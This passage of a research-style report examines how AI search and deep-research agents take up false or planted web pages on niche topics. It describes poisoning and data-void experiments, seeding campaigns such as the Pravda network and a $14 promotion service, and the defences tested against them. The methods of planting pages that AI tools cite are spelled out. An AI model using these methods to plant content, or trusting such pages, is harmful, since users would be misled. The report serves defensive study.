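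This classification misses most errors caused by false pages. A report that accurately repeats the blog's 1938 flood date has no grounding error. The mistake could count as neglected evidence if the agent also retrieved the newspaper column, but if it found only the blog, the method would record no error. An agent could therefore improve on every column of the table and still adopt most of the false conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' study.

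### Defences

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, added to the user's question, to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected, qualified or removed what it couldn't support. The table gives the range of adoption rates across the three language models.

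| Defence | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification instruction | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using the instruction and the check together worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen. With Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both, worse than with the instruction alone (57%) or the check alone (58%). The checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, including the false documents, so it could find a false document and take it as confirmation. The same could happen on the real web.

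General advice to verify also had a limited effect in *DRNOISE*, where it raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two instructions that specifically told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised the score to 67 and 64. Because those instructions anticipated the trap in the test, the results show that the model can do the checking, but not that a user would know to ask for it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question fixed and state exactly what each piece of evidence supported. This cut its use of the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3% without lowering its accuracy on the ordinary questions.

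Scepticism can also reduce accuracy. When Yang, Song and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew, use of the wrong answer fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the models to search again when results conflicted reduced use of the wrong answer only to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy. On a niche topic, searching again is the better instruction, because a model has little knowledge of its own to compare with the page.

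### How far the results apply

These experiments guaranteed, or nearly guaranteed, that an agent would meet the false page. On the real web, the chance of that, $e$ in the formula, could be tiny. If false pages reached 5% of research runs, and agents adopted them as often as in Zhu and colleagues' standard setting (67% on average), about 3% of reports would contain a planted conclusion. Nobody has measured $e$ for deep research on the open web, and it probably varies widely between topics. False pages hardly changed the answers in the NAVER experiment, but they were clickbait on well-covered questions, which is a weaker test than a detailed document on a subject with few other sources.

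Some of Zhu and colleagues' false conclusions concern things that don't exist, like the chemistry feature, and the web probably has no page denying them. This could make the agents look more easily misled than they are. But *DRNOISE* and *Synthetic Web* both supplied true evidence that contradicted the false page, and accuracy fell just as sharply, so the lack of a contradicting page can't fully explain the agents' errors.

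Most of the tests ran language models inside simple research programs, not paid products. A company can add its own filters, source rules and training to its product. A different program does seem to help a little. GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% in MiroFlow and from 81.7% to 15.7% in the standard program. Gemini Deep Research is the only commercial research mode that any of these teams tested with false documents. In the Cornell Tech simulation, too, the systems that repeated misleading text were free ones.

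*Synthetic Web* tested models from 2024 and 2025, but *DRNOISE* found similar failures in the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. General ability was a poor guide to robustness in *DRNOISE*. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 solved almost the same share of tasks without the false summary, but with it GPT-5.4 solved 15.7% and MiMo only 1%. Yang, Song and colleagues ran part of their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and all four gave the planted answer about half of the time. They switched to the wrong answer on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without tools. This test was harsh because the researchers rewrote the answer wherever it appeared in the results, which left the agents little true evidence. It is also sensible to trust search over memory for facts that change often.

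None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model. The nearest evidence comes from *Era by Eon* (2026), which tests agents on company records. In one question, two business systems held conflicting amounts, and a field in one record identified the other system as authoritative. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in only one. This is a single question about internal records, and web pages rarely have a field that identifies which source to believe.

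## Why niche topics have little independent corroboration

When a careful reader can't tell from a page alone whether it is right, they look for other pages that agree. Agreement is good evidence only if the pages reached the same conclusion independently. Pages on niche topics often haven't done so, because they have few sources to draw on.

### Counting sources

Independent corroboration is support from sources that did not copy one another or draw on the same original. The Alder Fork newspaper column and the town's page both give a flood as the reason the library moved. They corroborate each other unless the writer of the town's page relied on the older column.

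Bayes' rule gives the value of each page. It is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{page asserts the claim} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{page asserts the claim} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose a claim starts out 20% likely, and a page is four times likelier to assert it if it is true. The starting odds are $0.2/0.8 = 1/4$. One page multiplies them by 4, which gives even odds, or 50%. Three independent pages give

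$$\tfrac14 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 16, \qquad \frac{16}{17} \approx 94\%$$

If two of the three pages are copies of the other, they add no evidence, because a copier would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. Each copy multiplies the odds by 1, so the claim's probability stays at 50%. An agent that counts them as three independent sources will report the claim as close to certain.

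Usually nobody knows whether a page is a copy. Suppose each page, when written independently, asserts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, a ratio of four. Suppose also that a second page has an even chance of being a copy of the first. If the first page asserts the claim, the second does too with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ if the claim is true and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$ if it is false, a ratio of only 1.5. Two pages that each have an even chance of being a copy of the first would raise a probability of 50% to 69%, while two independent pages would raise it to 94%.

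Pages can agree without copying one another and still provide no corroboration. If two chatbots answering from memory both describe a Carnegie grant to Alder Fork, each has made the typical guess, and the training text they share is in effect their common source. Conversely, a historian who checks a date against the mill's account books before reprinting it has added evidence, even if the sentence is copied word for word.

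A peer-reviewed paper may not be an independent source either. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted fake papers about it. Chatbots described the condition as real, even though at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. NDTV reports that researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the fake papers in the journal *Cureus*. An agent that found a fake paper and the *Cureus* article would have had two sources by different authors, one of them in a journal, but both would trace back to the same invention.

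### Three pages from one blog post

Suppose Alder Fork also has a covered bridge, and only three pages online mention its age: a travel site, a list of the county's bridges and a heritage page. All three date it to 1887. A language model wrote all of them from one blog post, whose author had misread the 1867 on the bridge's plate. The blogger has since taken the post down.

An agent researching the bridge would find three sites that agree but use different wording. Its best clue that they share a source would be an oddity that appears in all three. If they all misspell the builder's name in the same way, for example, one source almost certainly lies behind them, because separate writers rarely make the same mistake. Editors of ancient texts use similar evidence to work out which manuscripts descend from which.

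The agent could also compare publication dates, look for the deleted post in a web archive, and check whether the sites have the same owner. The three linked "best software" sites that Trellner Research found each have a blog of exactly six posts, all about other brands in the group. To someone reading only one of the blogs, the posts would look like endorsements from an outside site.

Opening the original source helps most, if it still exists. In a test of AI search tools on "Kyloren syndrome", a condition from a parody paper, Google's AI Overview presented it as real, but ChatGPT's search noted that it came from a parody (The Decoder).

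But if the blog post is no longer online and the rewrites are clean, nothing online distinguishes this case from three rewrites of a correct post. Further searches would return the same three pages. The agent should then report that three pages give 1887, that they may share an origin, and that none of them cites a record.

A careful human researcher would also start by tracing the earliest source, but could then look beyond the web. They could write to the blogger, ask the historical society, check the county engineer's files, or settle the matter by going to read the plate. An agent usually can't do any of that, but it can tell its user whom to ask.

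### Data voids

A data void is a search query for which little genuine material exists. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines it more broadly, to include queries whose results are "deeply problematic". Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, coined the term. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd recalls that in 2016 the two of them were watching conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers try to capture search terms that hardly anyone used by building clusters of pages around them. According to boyd, Google later adopted the term "information gap" for the same thing.

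Golebiewski and boyd's example of a quiet void is much like Alder Fork. Harrold-Oklaunion, in Texas, has about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but most of the first page came from services such as AccuWeather and City-Data, which generate a page for every town in the country. In February 2018 Bing recorded so few searches for the name that they suspected the searches were their own. They judged that one person could put a new site on the first page with modest effort.

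Data voids and niche topics overlap, but a void belongs to a particular query rather than a whole topic. Even when people have written a great deal about a subject, searching for a phrase that only one side uses can return only that side's pages. One example is "crisis actors", a coined term that conspiracy theorists pushed after mass shootings.

AI answers may make data voids harder to notice. A page of search results containing only blogs and fringe forums looks odd, while a written answer reads the same whatever its sources. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 voids, published one page in each and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. These pages appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as citations. Only 26.8% of the cited or used content came with a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped slightly at most.

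### An invented protocol and an invented championship

A larger experiment compared a subject that had no existing coverage with one that had plenty. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published 27 articles on nine ordinary posting sites in April 2026. A third were about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for stopping bubbles from forming in spacecraft fuel tanks. Another third argued that AI would replace junior programmers, and the rest promoted a keyboard that doesn't exist. The researchers then asked ten AI search tools about each topic every day for a week.

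| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers citing them, after a tool's first citation | Answers repeating their made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

All four of the tools aimed mainly at English speakers (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) cited the protocol, but only Perplexity cited either of the other topics. The likely reason is competition from other pages. No other page contained the protocol's name, so a search for it could return little else that was relevant, whereas thousands of pages already discussed AI and programming jobs. The keyboard was also fictitious, but the questions about it asked what to buy, and pages about real keyboards could answer those. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in novelty, competition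 and type of question, so the experiment can't isolate one cause.

Their follow-up also suggests that the result for the protocol was not a fluke. They invented ten more things, including a toy, a theme park and a bookstore, and published only three posts about each. AI search tools cited nine of the ten, with a median of five tools per topic. The exception was a scented storage box whose name the tools apparently misread.

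Liu and colleagues counted citations and repeated details, not endorsements, and an answer could cite an article in order to doubt it. They also tested ordinary AI search, not deep research modes, which might look further. But the term was invented, so a deeper search would have found nothing more, and the right answer would have been that only a few unsupported posts mention it.

The researchers also paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes it had put 13 posts on five sites, from accounts with histories in unrelated businesses. An hour later Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, cited one of them. By the arithmetic above, the 13 posts count as one page, though they would look like wide coverage. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate text across sites, posts made within minutes of each other and accounts that abruptly change subject. Nobody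 has measured how often those signs appear on innocent pages.

A single web page can be enough to get AI systems to repeat a false claim about a niche topic. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first. As evidence he cited a 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which he had made up. He describes the test in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

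The subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for it is a flat line. The subject was also harmless, and a tool might reasonably treat a reporter's own site as a good source on that reporter, but it would be unreasonable to treat the site as an independent source on whether the reporter had won anything.

### Deliberate seeding or data voids?

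Researchers disagree about why AI answers sometimes contain Russian state propaganda. One explanation is that it is planted deliberately. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the Pravda network, run from Moscow, as about 150 sites that look independent but republish state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found its pages in Common Crawl and concludes that the network is almost certainly meant to shape language models' answers.

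The other explanation is data voids. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that flooding the web had worked. Chatbots referred to Pravda sites mostly on questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, and often to debunk the sites' claims.

Other tests have produced very different rates. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported the highest early figure, which The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* breaks down. GDI deliberately chose thinly covered topics for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) collected 18,263 answers during Latvia's 2026 election.

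| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | 33.5% of answers repeated the story; 48.2% identified it as disinformation |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on Kremlin narratives | 5% repeated disinformation; 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites |
| GDI | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |
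| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election, by language | Hostile-state sources cited in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. NewsGuard and GDI both looked for weak spots, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) reports a larger automated audit in which leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, least of all on general questions about Ukraine. When they did give the Kremlin's account, they questioned it more than half the time. The Latvian result is also consistent with a retrieval problem. Exposure varied mainly with the language of the question and didn't rise as the vote approached, as it might have if a campaign had been timed for the election.

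The two explanations are less opposed than the titles imply. The evidence that someone is trying to seed AI answers is strong, but whether the attempt works depends on what else there is to retrieve. Ridl makes a similar point, that disinformation does best on obscure topics until credible outlets notice. So a void can explain why a page reached the answer even when someone wrote the page for that purpose. On well-covered subjects, 3.6 million articles seem to have had little effect on AI answers.

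### Useful and fragile in the same place

The strengths and weaknesses of web search on niche topics meet in one argument:

1. A model remembers little about a niche topic.
2. Where a page has the answer, search therefore supplies most of what the model gets right.
3. A niche topic has few pages, and even fewer independent ones.
4. A handful of bad pages can therefore make up most of the evidence, with neither memory nor other pages to expose them.

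If all four hold, search is most useful and most fragile on the same topics.

The first two steps are well supported for topics with at least a page or two online. Search on these topics is fragile, but it can still be more accurate than memory. In the accuracy formula for the Alder Fork library, suppose false pages cut the chance of a correct answer from a retrieved page from 85% to 40%. Accuracy with search falls from 53% to 26%, which is still five times the closed-book figure. The harm comes from the wrong answers, because a model with no page may decline or hedge, while a model with a false page gives a definite answer and a working link.

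Thin coverage probably matters more for letting a false page into the results than for making it persuasive. In the MisKnow-Agent experiment, a single false document was enough to mislead more than half of the reports, and adding more barely raised the rate. The difference between the invented protocol and the programmers also supports this, although it is only one comparison. The last step of the argument therefore needs correcting, because it suggests that bad pages mislead agents by outnumbering good ones, as three would among five pages but not among a thousand.

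False dates can spread without any motive, as the genealogy blog's did. Obscure topics may attract little spam, since nobody earns money by lying about the age of a covered bridge. Golebiewski and boyd accept that most data voids can be harmless until something draws attention to them. But pages that cost almost nothing to make don't need much profit, which is why small towns across America already have generated pages, though most of these are empty rather than false.

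Many niche topics have one excellent source, which may be all the agent needs. In the worked example, a source that is 64 times more likely to assert a claim if it is true than if it is false raises the probability from 20% to 94% by itself, as much as three independent ordinary pages do. The historical society, which holds the library's records, might be that reliable on the founding date. For local history and similar subjects, this weakens the argument considerably, provided the agent finds the source and recognises its quality. It may do neither, because rankers and models both tend to favour polished prose. And if the society's volunteer mistyped a year, the agent will have no other source to check it against.

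Popular subjects can also have few independent sources. A search for the best project-management software returns plenty of pages, but many come from companies with something to sell. Fragility therefore depends on the number of independent sources, which tends to be low on niche topics.

### Which niche topics are exposed

Products are probably the most exposed, because a recommendation is worth money and anyone can publish one. Small companies are probably a close second. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked answers to 651 questions about products and companies from June to September 2026. ChatGPT cited two pages per answer on average, and 64% of its citations went to the providers' own websites. Those sites are the right place to look up a price or an opening time, but they aren't independent evidence that the product works. Gemini cited ten pages per answer, 83% of them on other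 sites, but a company can also post on many of those sites, so a longer list isn't necessarily more independent.

Newly coined terms are vulnerable for a different reason, because whoever coins a term can write every page about it. This applies to invented supplements and fake medical conditions, but also to honest jargon that one consultancy made up and twenty blogs repeated. An agent should look for someone who uses the term but didn't get it from the originator, and say so if it finds nobody.

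Local history, minor battles, obscure beetles and repealed by-laws are less exposed to deliberate falsification, because few people gain from it and each topic tends to have a specialist catalogue, archive or society behind it. The usual problem is that pages copy an honest mistake from each other, or that no page exists at all. Even within an exposed subject, some facts are safer than others. For example, a small company's registration date is easier to verify than its claim to be the market leader, because the date is in a public register.

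A topic that few people search for can become exposed to manipulation within hours. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Golebiewski and boyd describe how people tried to link the town's name with the left-wing movement Antifa while there was still little else to find. Within hours, *Newsweek* had run a headline attributing that claim to far-right media. Search pages cut the headline off after "Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders", so the accusation appeared under *Newsweek*'s name without the attribution.
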